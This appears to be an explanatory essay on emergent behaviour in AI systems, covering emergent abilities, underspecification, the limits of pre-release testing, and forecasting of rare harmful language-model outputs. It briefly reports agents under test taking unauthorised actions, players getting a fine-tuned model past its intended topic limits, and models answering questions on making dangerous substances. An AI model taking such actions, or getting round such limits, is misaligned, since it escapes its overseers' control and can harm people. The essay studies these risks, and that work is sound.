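# Emergent behaviour in AI systems as a safety risk in healthcare, finance and autonomous driving

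## What is emergent behaviour in an AI system?

Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn from conversations with Twitter users. Tay picked up racist behaviour and conspiracy theories within twenty-four hours of going online (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, 2022).

Nobody at Microsoft programmed that behaviour, and an engineer reading the code beforehand would not have found it. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that a system's designers did not specify and could not readily infer from the system's parts. It may be harmless, useful or dangerous. It is most dangerous in safety-critical uses, where an error can kill or injure people or do them serious financial harm. Medicine, lending, trading and driving all have such uses.

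*The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) traces the word "emergent" to Lewes in 1875 and gives common examples, such as neurons that together produce memory and ants that forage without a central command. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul applied the idea to software and expected unwanted emergent behaviour to grow as systems became larger and more connected.

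Scholars do not agree on what counts as emergent. *Emergence* (2025), an overview that runs from physics to sociology, settles on novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Other writers also link emergence to an observer's surprise, and *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) finds this link across many fields. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby (2013) asked whether the failures he described were emergent or just unexpected. He answered "probably the latter", though he thought it might still be useful to treat them as a different kind of failure in complicated enough settings.

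For safety, whether a behaviour is unexpected matters more than whether it is novel in the philosophical sense, because engineers can guard against a novel property they foresee. But what is unexpected depends on what people know at the time, so a behaviour that was emergent in one product can be a known hazard in the next.

### Models, training and agents

In conventional software, engineers write the rules. In machine learning, they choose a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a computer trains it by adjusting those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn a good score. The engineers choose the examples, the score and the general form of the function, but not the rule that training produces. With a neural network (a model built from layers of simple connected units), they often cannot read the rule either. Tan and colleagues note that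 even experts sometimes cannot work out how an output came from an input.

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Developers often then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as medical questions. They may also use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that earn a higher numerical reward become more likely.

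An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with software tools, without a human approving each step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually build an agent by connecting a model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and the user states the goal in ordinary language.

Every model meets situations in use that differ somewhat from those in its training, and this difference is called distribution shift. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write it as

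P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y)

where x is an input, y is the correct answer to it, and P is the probability of meeting the two together. The inputs can therefore look just as they did before while the correct answers have changed. A house with the same floor area and the same postcode may sell for much less after a slump. Tan and colleagues give a case in which the inputs themselves are new: a self-driving car that learned from Swedish data would have no experience of jumping kangaroos if its owners took it to Australia. Agents complicate matters further because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out, their own actions can change the environment they then have to work in.

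### Three sources of emergent behaviour

Some emergent behaviour comes from the data or the reward, because training strengthens any pattern that raises the score, whether or not the designers intended it. Tan and colleagues report that the automated essay grader for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, favoured longer words and longer essays over relevant content, and so marked memorised text too highly. Nobody had asked for this preference, which presumably arose because length correlated with quality in the essays used to build the grader and is much easier to measure.

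Emergent behaviour can also come from scale, as when a network with more adjustable numbers and more training data has abilities that a smaller one of the same design lacks. For example, a model trained only to predict text may fail to add three-digit numbers when it is small but add them correctly when it is large. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists this kind of scaling among the conditions for emergence, but also notes that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because engineers build them to produce a particular behaviour, and a language model is in a sense engineered. Researchers also disagree about whether the new abilities appear suddenly.

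The remaining source of emergent behaviour is interaction, as AI systems affect one another and the people and infrastructure around them. The outcome can be harmful even when each system behaves as intended, which is Xing and Lin's central point about emergence in *Looking Forward* (2025). Their examples include unintended collusion between agents and feedback loops that amplify small effects into catastrophic failures. They argue that such outcomes are hard to predict because no agent has a view of the whole system, small changes can have disproportionate effects, and some behaviour appears only when many agents run together.

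Predictive policing shows how a model's interaction with people can produce emergent behaviour. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a feedback loop in which police make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, those arrests become training data for the next model, and its predictions repeat the bias. Adjusting the model for fairness does not break the loop, because much of it lies outside the model, in where officers go and whom they arrest.

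The sources can combine. Tay learned its behaviour from data that came from its interaction with users. The distinction still matters because it affects where an engineer has to look. An engineer can find a learned preference for long words by examining one model on its own, but may miss a harmful interaction that way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* warns that agents that appear safe in separate tests can produce an unsafe result together.

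### What emergent behaviour is not

Rueß and Burton (2022) explain in *Safe AI* that safety engineers used to concentrate on coding errors and hardware faults. Engineers could model how each component fails and trace the fault through the system to the dangerous action, but emergent behaviour may involve no fault to trace.

Misuse begins with the user. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an AI system can accurately follow a harmful instruction, in which case the harm comes from the user's purpose and the system does what the user intended. Misuse need not be malicious, and Tan and colleagues count leaving the driver's seat of a moving semi-autonomous car as an example.

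A known error rate also differs from emergent behaviour. Suppose a screening program misses four in every hundred tumours, both in trials and in the clinic. Those misses harm patients, but the hospital knew the figure when it bought the program and could plan around it, for instance by adding a second reader. If nearly all the misses came from one make of scanner and nobody had known, the program would have a behaviour that the overall figure did not show.

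These boundaries are not sharp:

- Deep learning software often keeps running despite a mistake in its code, as Tan and colleagues note, so a bug can pass for something the model learned.
- A taxonomy by Fromm, which *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) summarises, counts the faults of technical systems as the simplest kind of unintentional emergence.
- A behaviour can move from one category to another as people learn about it. No designer specified that language models should invent citations and facts, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* now treats these "hallucinations" as a familiar weakness, and as one reason why adopting such systems in medicine and finance is difficult. A hospital that installs a language model today cannot reasonably call an invented reference unforeseeable.

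### A narrower definition

Tan and colleagues use the term more strictly. In their framework, emergent behaviour risk comes from new behaviour that a system acquires after deployment, through continual learning or self-organisation. A model learns continually when it updates itself as new data arrives, and systems self-organise when their interactions produce a collective pattern, as in a swarm.

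Tay meets this definition, but the essay grader does not, because its preference was already there when it went into service. The framework puts the grader under design risk and the Swedish car under training data risk.

The strict definition makes it easier to identify what raises the danger. One factor is the range of things the system can do. A program that only picks out names in a text can do less damage through a new behaviour than a chatbot can. Another factor is the number of systems that interact. On this account, swarm behaviour among self-driving cars is more likely when they make up most of the traffic than when they are a small minority.

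But the strict definition leaves out a great deal. Tan and colleagues themselves say that the most commonly discussed systems learn from fixed datasets. A fixed model can carry a pattern that its makers never noticed, and that pattern can harm a patient or borrower just as much as one that develops after release. The broader definition therefore seems more useful for medicine, finance and driving. The distinction is also becoming harder to make, since developers are working on models that form long-term memories and learn continuously from their users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names this as a key area of development.

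Emergent behaviour is not necessarily bad under either definition. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an unexpected strategy can be acceptable, since it may satisfy both the formal score and the purpose behind it. For example, AI systems have found algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A strategy becomes a problem when it gets its high score by exploiting something the designers left out, such as a constraint they forgot to state or a side effect they did not measure. Both kinds of strategy can score well, so somebody has to check the strategy against what the designers wanted, which is much harder if they never wrote it down.

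### Safety as a property of the whole system

Safety engineers use "emergent" in a related sense that does not require surprise. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, calls safety an emergent property because it belongs to the whole system rather than to any one part. Nobody can judge whether a brake is safe without knowing the car, the driver and the road. Dobbe applies her work to AI and counts the software, operators, companies and regulators as parts of the system.

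Leveson's first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A reliable component does what its specification requires, but the specification may not cover the situation that arises. And an unreliable sensor may do no harm if every failure brings the machine to a safe halt. Leveson's method therefore starts with hazards, which are system states that lead to an accident under worst-case conditions, and derives constraints that keep the system out of them.

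Dobbe illustrates this with a crash on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida. A Tesla Model S was running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, when a tractor trailer drove across the highway in front of it. The car did not brake, and its driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both drivers. It also found that Tesla had not designed the control system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that Autopilot's design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. On these findings, the software did not malfunction, and the accident came from combining it with a driver who relied on it too much.

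System safety offers a way of finding such gaps beforehand. Whatever controls a process, whether a person or a program, needs four things:

1. a goal that includes the safety constraints;
2. the ability to act on the process;
3. the ability to observe its state;
4. an adequate model of how it behaves.

Leveson argues that accidents often happen when the controller's model of a process does not match the real process. The Florida crash also involved a failure of observation. According to Tesla, neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky.

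The crash is a poor example of behaviour that nobody could have predicted, since Dobbe counts a crossing truck among the predictable scenarios, but it does support Leveson's point that checking components one at a time is not enough. The harder problem for her approach is deciding where the system ends. Rueß and Burton describe heavy traffic in which human drivers mix with automated cars from several manufacturers, each following its own norms. Together the vehicles can form a temporary system over which individual manufacturers have little or no control, and it is unclear how much of that traffic a safety analysis of one car should include.

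### Is "emergent" an excuse?

Some critics suspect that the word "emergent" excuses engineers too easily. In *designing for emergent behavior*, Nygard (2002) noted that people sometimes use it as a synonym for "unpredictable", which in traditional systems design means "sloppy". An essay on the website Erasmatazz argues that designers who welcome emergence cannot be sure that a behaviour they did not anticipate will be wonderful and not catastrophic. It adds that there are far more ways to get something wrong than to get it right, and that software makers who would take credit for a lucky accident must also take the blame for crashes.

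Recent evidence gives the complaint some support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than a hundred contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society, states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use these methods.

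Calling a behaviour "emergent" describes what the designers could foresee, but does not settle who is responsible for it. Designers can also foresee a behaviour in part. Microsoft could not have listed Tay's remarks in advance, but it could have guessed that some Twitter users would feed abuse to a chatbot that learned from them. Dobbe, drawing on earlier work with Raji, goes further and argues that we should expect AI models to fail, and should therefore focus scrutiny on the safeguards meant to catch the failure.

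During the COVID-19 pandemic, an American house-buying company's neural network produced inaccurate price forecasts, and its automated system bought more than 6,000 houses. Tan and colleagues report losses of over $420 million. The company may have been unable to predict how the forecasts would go wrong, but it decided how much the system could buy without human intervention. A competitor that used human supervision was relatively unharmed.

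## Do new abilities appear in AI models without warning?

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether anyone can predict the abilities a language model gains as it gets larger. The answer matters to a hospital or bank about to install a new version, because if these abilities are unpredictable, the new version may do things that nobody has thought to test.

### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They gathered published results from several families of models and plotted test scores against model size. On many tasks, scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply.

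Arithmetic in GPT-3, a family of models from OpenAI, is a much-cited example. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%.

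Experts have misjudged the effect of making a model larger. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meaning called Word in Context, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. But Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, beat chance once it reached 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues warned against treating such thresholds as fixed, since better training data might produce the same ability in a smaller model.

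### How scoring can produce a jump

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that the chance of getting a single token right, p, rises smoothly with the number of parameters, N:

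p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c > 0 and α < 0

If an answer has L tokens, the score requires all of them to be right, and errors are independent of one another, then

whole-answer accuracy ≈ p(N)^L

The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps. For ten steps it gives:

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
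| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

As accuracy on each step rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the average number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, but the chance of a fully correct answer rises more than eightfold, so a researcher who plots only fully correct answers will see a jump.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. With a 0.50 chance of getting each step right, the model gets about one whole answer in a thousand right, so it will probably score zero on a hundred-question test and look incapable. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, every GPT-3 model they could query did better than chance on the arithmetic.

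Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed there. One rule gives credit only for an exact match with the correct text, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option highest. On some tasks, the scores of Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump under the ranking rule. The jumps disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The team also created a jump in the scores of image-recognition models by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly.

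Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks that need no long answer.

Schaeffer put his case more strongly in public than in the paper. He told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and explicitly does not deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

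### Where the dispute stands

Two replies from 2024 make it hard to attribute every sudden gain in ability to scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models performed on two large multiple-choice exams, one of them Chinese, over the course of training. Performance began to improve markedly once a model's average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and the same turning point appeared with the Brier score. This conflicts with the LaMDA result, although the models and tests were different.

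The other reply, *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), uses an artificial retrieval task that a network can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Changing the scoring does not remove that threshold. The result is convincing, but it shows only that real thresholds can exist, not that diagnosis or credit analysis has one.

Later work has not settled whether these abilities appear suddenly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes them as abrupt, but raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if a finer measure shows steady progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that the suddenness is contested. The way tests were scored probably explains much of the original evidence, especially in arithmetic, but it does not seem to explain all of it.

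### Does this reassure a hospital or a bank?

Gradual improvement on individual steps is only partly reassuring, because hospitals and banks usually need the whole answer to be right. If a model calculates a drug dose in ten steps and gets one unit conversion wrong, the patient may receive the wrong dose even if the other nine steps are right. A bank that asks a model to work out an applicant's disposable income has the same problem. For these users, the relevant score is the one that counts only fully correct answers, and that score does rise steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure arguably depends on what people want from the system.

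Their argument does give developers a way to estimate the success rate for a whole task from the success rate for each step, before a larger model exists. But the estimate depends on errors being independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not. A model that misreads a patient's weight, for example, will probably get several later steps wrong too. When errors cluster like this, more answers are fully correct than estimated, so the success rate for each step is a poorer guide to the whole task.

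A small drop in accuracy per step can also cause a large drop in fully correct answers. If unfamiliar records reduce accuracy from 99% to 95% per step, the share of fully correct answers falls from 90% to 60%. A bank that monitored only the individual steps might dismiss the change as minor.

Even when an ability improves smoothly with model size, someone who sees only a few points on the curve gets little warning. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four sizes of GPT-3, the largest of which had about 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A hospital that replaces an old model with a new one sees just two points, so it can experience a sudden change where a researcher with enough data would see steady progress.

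### A stricter meaning of emergence

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that research on language models uses the word "emergence" too loosely. They say that in complexity science, emergence requires a simpler, higher-level description of a system that still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. Emergence need not be sudden, and a surprising test score is not enough to show it. A computer program may work only after someone adds the final piece of code, but that jump in performance does not make the program emergent.

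They list five conditions and use the term when at least some of them hold:

- **Scaling:** adding more components produces a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces an organisation that needs a new description.
- **Compression:** the system uses condensed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
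- **Novel bases:** the system finds a new set of basic elements with which to encode regularities.
- **Generalisation:** abilities from one task help with different tasks.

To apply this test to a language model, researchers have to look inside the network. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to form an internal representation of the board. But a later study described this representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network relied on it to predict moves was weak.

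Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent abilities in language models is provocative but incomplete. Nobody has conclusively shown that the abilities are general, that simpler models lack them, and that they are unexpected given the training data. The last condition is particularly hard to check because human writing contains so much information about the world that training on it may amount to a kind of programming.

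Others use a different test for emergence. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the abilities are genuinely emergent because they arise from many simple units working together, and nobody can derive them from the individual units. He thinks people debating the scoring miss this. McKenzie, in the overview *Emergence*, points out that nobody has established that a novel property must be unpredictable or appear suddenly, or that either feature is enough to make a property novel. On any of these accounts, a jump in a test score does little to show whether an ability is emergent.

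A model that fails the strict test may be harder to make safe. Krakauer and colleagues value emergence because a simpler description gives people a means of control. If engineers had such a description of a medical model, they could predict how the model would treat a new kind of patient. Without one, they have to examine its abilities case by case.

### Predicting the average and predicting the particular

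A model's average error in predicting text falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power, so they can estimate the benefit of a larger model before paying for it. But they cannot tell from this trend which abilities the model will have. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, drew this distinction in 2022, and it holds whichever side is right about the jumps. They compare it with weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the conditions on a given day.

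They tested the point by having their models predict whether a defendant would reoffend, a task they thought no language model should perform in practice. They used records from Broward County, Florida, and compared their models with COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. When the description of a defendant included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white defendants. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, but the model made this error less often than COMPAS in both groups. The researchers warned that such records contain errors and biases.

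Accuracy in this experiment rose with model size, and the result was troubling even without a sudden jump. The model had acquired a biased version of a skill its developers had not intended to give it, and they discovered this by asking it questions. The scoring argument does not help much here, because researchers can plot a smooth curve only for a task that somebody has already thought of, and no set of tests covers every question users might ask a general model.

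Some harmful tendencies are easier to forecast. The same researchers found that toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language in generated text, increased smoothly with model size. A developer who measures toxicity in small models can therefore expect more in a larger one and prepare for it.

Users may also find abilities that a product was meant to block. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players worked out how to make it discuss any subject. With AI agents, an unexpected ability can lead directly to an unexpected action. Agents under test took unauthorised actions in several incidents in 2026. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the news agency Anadolu that not every case should be treated as "rogue AI", and he suspected companies of hype. Bruce Schneier, a security expert also interviewed by Anadolu, thought the growing number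 of cases made them hard to dismiss as publicity.

### A summariser that also diagnoses

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital has a model that developers validated only for summarising medical literature. A doctor shows it a description of a patient, and it offers a diagnosis that sounds plausible but may be wrong. The tone and terminology are as confident as in its summaries, and nothing in the output indicates that the model was never checked for diagnosis.

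The validation is of little use to the doctor at this point. Developers would presumably validate a summariser by comparing its summaries with the original papers, which would not tell them how often it misses a serious illness. Regulators who approve a product for one stated use have the same problem.

Hekler and Buettner call such abilities "fundamentally unpredictable" and cite Schaeffer and colleagues in support, although that paper argues that many apparent jumps are predictable. Hekler and Buettner's example does not depend on so strong a claim. They report that general models can suggest diagnoses without specific training, so a hospital today can foresee that a summariser built on one might do so. The hospital cannot know without further tests how good the diagnoses are, or for which patients they fail.

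Even those further tests may not stay valid. Hekler and Buettner warn that an ability can change or disappear when developers fine-tune a model for a clinical task. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can also make its performance collapse past a certain point, although larger models tolerate more compression. A hospital that runs a compressed copy on its own computers therefore needs to test that copy, even if the developer has tested the original.

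## Why does testing before release miss harmful behaviour?

A hospital can test the exact model it plans to install and still miss harmful behaviour. Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size, and others are of kinds nobody has anticipated. Two models with the same test score can also behave differently outside the test conditions.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and that one use does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the largest value left satisfies

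(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model handles 10,000 medical test cases without a harmful error, its true rate of harmful errors could still be as high as 300 in a million uses. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The true rate may be much lower or even zero, but the hospital can't tell from the test. If the model makes one harmful error in the 10,000 cases, the limit rises to about 470 in a million. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million cases without a harmful error, and somebody would have to check every answer.

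The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones and are independent. If the 10,000 cases came from only 100 patients, they might provide little more evidence than 100 independent cases, and the limit would be closer to 3%.

Engineers who build aircraft controls or power grids work to far stricter limits. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which are American scientific advisory bodies, gives one error in a billion as a common requirement for a safety-critical system that includes an algorithm. The best image-recognition program that the report cites gets 97.0% of answers right on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By the 3/n rule, proving an error rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take three billion trials without an error. The National Academies attribute part of the shortfall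 to the statistical assumptions behind machine learning, which discount rare events. Training a model to be right on average barely penalises it for getting a one-in-a-million case wrong.

### How many miles would be enough?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. They used the exact form of the rule:

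n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. Google's test cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require about 96 fatal crashes, and the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles over 400 years to have that many. Safer cars would need even more miles because they crash less often. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common, and a few million miles without one could be enough.

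The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. On the same assumptions, 2,500 cars would cover 275 million miles in about six months. A company with a large commercial service can therefore collect the evidence eventually, but by then it is already carrying the public. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) also warns that safety may be impossible to gauge accurately until a great many driverless cars are on the road. Evidence about deaths therefore has to come largely from monitoring after release.

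A fleet may have driven enough miles in total but not enough in its present form. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND calculation but points out that it assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. A software update or a move from a dry city to a snowy one violates that assumption. Applied strictly, the assumption would mean restarting the mile count after each change. That seems too harsh for a minor update, but there is no simple rule for how many of the old miles should still count.

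### Estimating the chance of something new

The 3/n rule works only if the tester knows what counts as a failure. Deaths are easy to define in advance, but emergent behaviour often is not. Statisticians do have a way of estimating how much remains unseen, called the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It needs a log of events sorted into types:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (total number of events)

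This works because an event would have been new to somebody who had seen only the rest of the log exactly when its type occurs once in the full log. The share of events in the log whose type occurs once is therefore a fair guess at how often the next event will be of a new type.

Suppose a company testing driverless cars logs 1,000 unusual events on the road, and 120 of them are the only one of their type. Dividing 120 by 1,000 gives an estimated 12% chance that the next unusual event will be of a type the company has never recorded. If the log later reaches 10,000 events with 200 one-off types, the estimate drops to 2%.

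The estimate has several weaknesses as a safety measure:

- It gives the chance of a new kind of event, but not how dangerous the event will be. A sofa on the motorway and a person lying on it would both count as one new type.
- It depends on how the engineers sort the log. If they put every animal under one heading there will be fewer one-off types than if they list deer, dogs and horses separately.
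- It covers only events that somebody noticed and wrote down, under conditions like those in which the log was made.

The last weakness matters most for cars. As Rueß and Burton explain, a driverless car works in an "open context", an environment that nobody can describe fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. The environment also changes, so the share of new events may fall for a while and then rise again, for instance when electric scooters arrive in a city.

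### Equal on the test, different in use

More test cases of the same sort do not help with underspecification, the condition in which many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain it with a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the number of days for which that person stays infectious. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people, I, grows as

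dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Early case counts therefore reveal only the difference β − 1/D. This difference is 0.25 for a disease with β = 0.5 and D = 4, and also for one with β = 0.3 and D = 20, so the two epidemics look the same in the first weeks. But if nothing interrupts them, about 15% of the population will be infected at the same time at the peak of the first, and about 53% at the peak of the second. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, so a computer fitting that data may return either pair, depending on where its search starts.

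Neural networks have many more adjustable numbers than this, and training usually starts by setting some of them at random. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly from different random starting points to see how much the starting point mattered.

One of their models predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. They used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and trained 15 versions of the model, five from different starting points for each of three types of network. On the usual test, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that rewards catching true cases without raising false alarms, so a hospital would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

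The researchers then ran a stress test, changing the inputs in a specific way to find out what the models relied on. Doctors diagnose this injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning as part of routine tests, and those who need closer watching have it measured at other times too. A model can therefore learn from the time of a test as well as its result. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the models' scores fell and spread further apart. Of two versions that differed only in their random starting point, one changed its predictions far more than the other. In both versions, some patients crossed the alarm threshold, but mostly at different points in their records.

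A hospital that moved its morning blood round to the afternoon might therefore have no trouble with one version but miss cases with another, and it could not have known from the original test which version it had.

An eye-screening model gave a similar result. Ten versions, again differing only in their random starting points, performed alike on 3,712 ordinary test images. Their scores varied more on 287 images from a type of camera not used in training, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 2.47, p = 0.007). With such small samples, the result is better evidence that the problem exists than of how much harm it does. In a separate experiment with 1,000 genetic models that predict eye pressure, a model's rank on British patients was only weakly related to its rank on other patients (a correlation of 0.135).

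Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Some chest X-ray models rely on such patterns. If a shortcut raises the score on the usual test, every well-trained model will tend to use it. With underspecification, versions of a model that score the same can differ in whether they use the shortcut. Lenders face underspecification too, because equally accurate credit models can reject different applicants.

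A version of the kidney model trained without the times of the lab tests did just as well on the usual evaluation, so removing an unwanted dependence need not reduce accuracy. But someone must first suspect that the time of day matters. Passing one stress test was also a poor predictor of passing another, and D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained copy and not to the method that produced it. A model retrained on the same data with the same code therefore needs to be tested again.

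These experiments date from 2020, and their largest language model had 340 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Larger models may reduce the problem somewhat, but the experiments also included a large image-recognition network trained on far more pictures than the standard one. Its accuracy varied between versions by about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and by 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

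### Simulators and tests of parts

A simulator can help with the problem Kalra and Paddock describe because it can cover far more miles than a test fleet, and it can repeat dangerous situations without hurting anybody. But it contains only the hazards that its developers added or that appeared in the recordings used to build it. Rueß and Burton mention that manhole covers can cause false radar reflections and that lens flare can distort a camera image. If a simulator's developers do not know that manhole covers have this effect, the simulated radar will work perfectly over every one of them. A billion simulated miles without a failure would then establish a very low upper limit on the failure rate in a world without such reflections, but would not establish any limit for real roads.

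Developers can try to make the car recognise situations unlike those in its training data. But the National Academies point out that this also assumes the training data varied in all the ways that matter, which nobody can check before the system goes into use.

Testing the parts of a system separately leaves a different gap. The National Academies find that research on machine learning has looked almost entirely at components in isolation, and they want engineers to reach the one-in-a-billion standard by combining imperfect components, such as a camera backed up by radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Six detectors that were each wrong 3% of the time would get there in theory, since

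0.03^6 ≈ 0.0000000007

This figure holds only if the detectors' errors are independent. If fog makes two of them fail at once, the real figure is much worse, and no amount of testing each detector alone would reveal it.

Testing the whole system is better, but there may be too many combinations of operating modes to try. Ten components with five modes each can combine in nearly ten million ways. Rueß and Burton add that cars now contain software of unknown origin and receive updates and new online services after release, so the possible combinations change. Testing one whole car also leaves out the other cars it will meet.

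### Can developers forecast rare behaviour?

Rare events are an unusually large problem for language models because people use them so much. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour that never occurred during development is likely to become prominent after release. Researchers at the companies that make these models have begun to forecast such behaviour instead of waiting for it.

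Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, who mostly work at Anthropic, use the fact that a model's answers vary. A question that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. For each question, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer will show a given harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

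For the riskiest questions, the score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. Here is an invented example in which the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase:

| Number of questions | Score of the riskiest question | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
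| 100 (tested) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

The developer in this example would probably see no harmful answer in testing and could still forecast that a larger release would bring one.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of questions asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast is still useful to a developer who would otherwise have had no warning. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it understates the risk.

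The researchers acknowledge several limits. They extended their forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas companies handle billions of requests. With only ten scores, an unlucky sample can tilt the line. They also did not test what happens when the questions after release differ from those in the test, as they will if users adapt their attacks or find new uses for the model. The method needs a named behaviour to look for, so it helps with rare events but not with kinds of behaviour nobody has seen yet.

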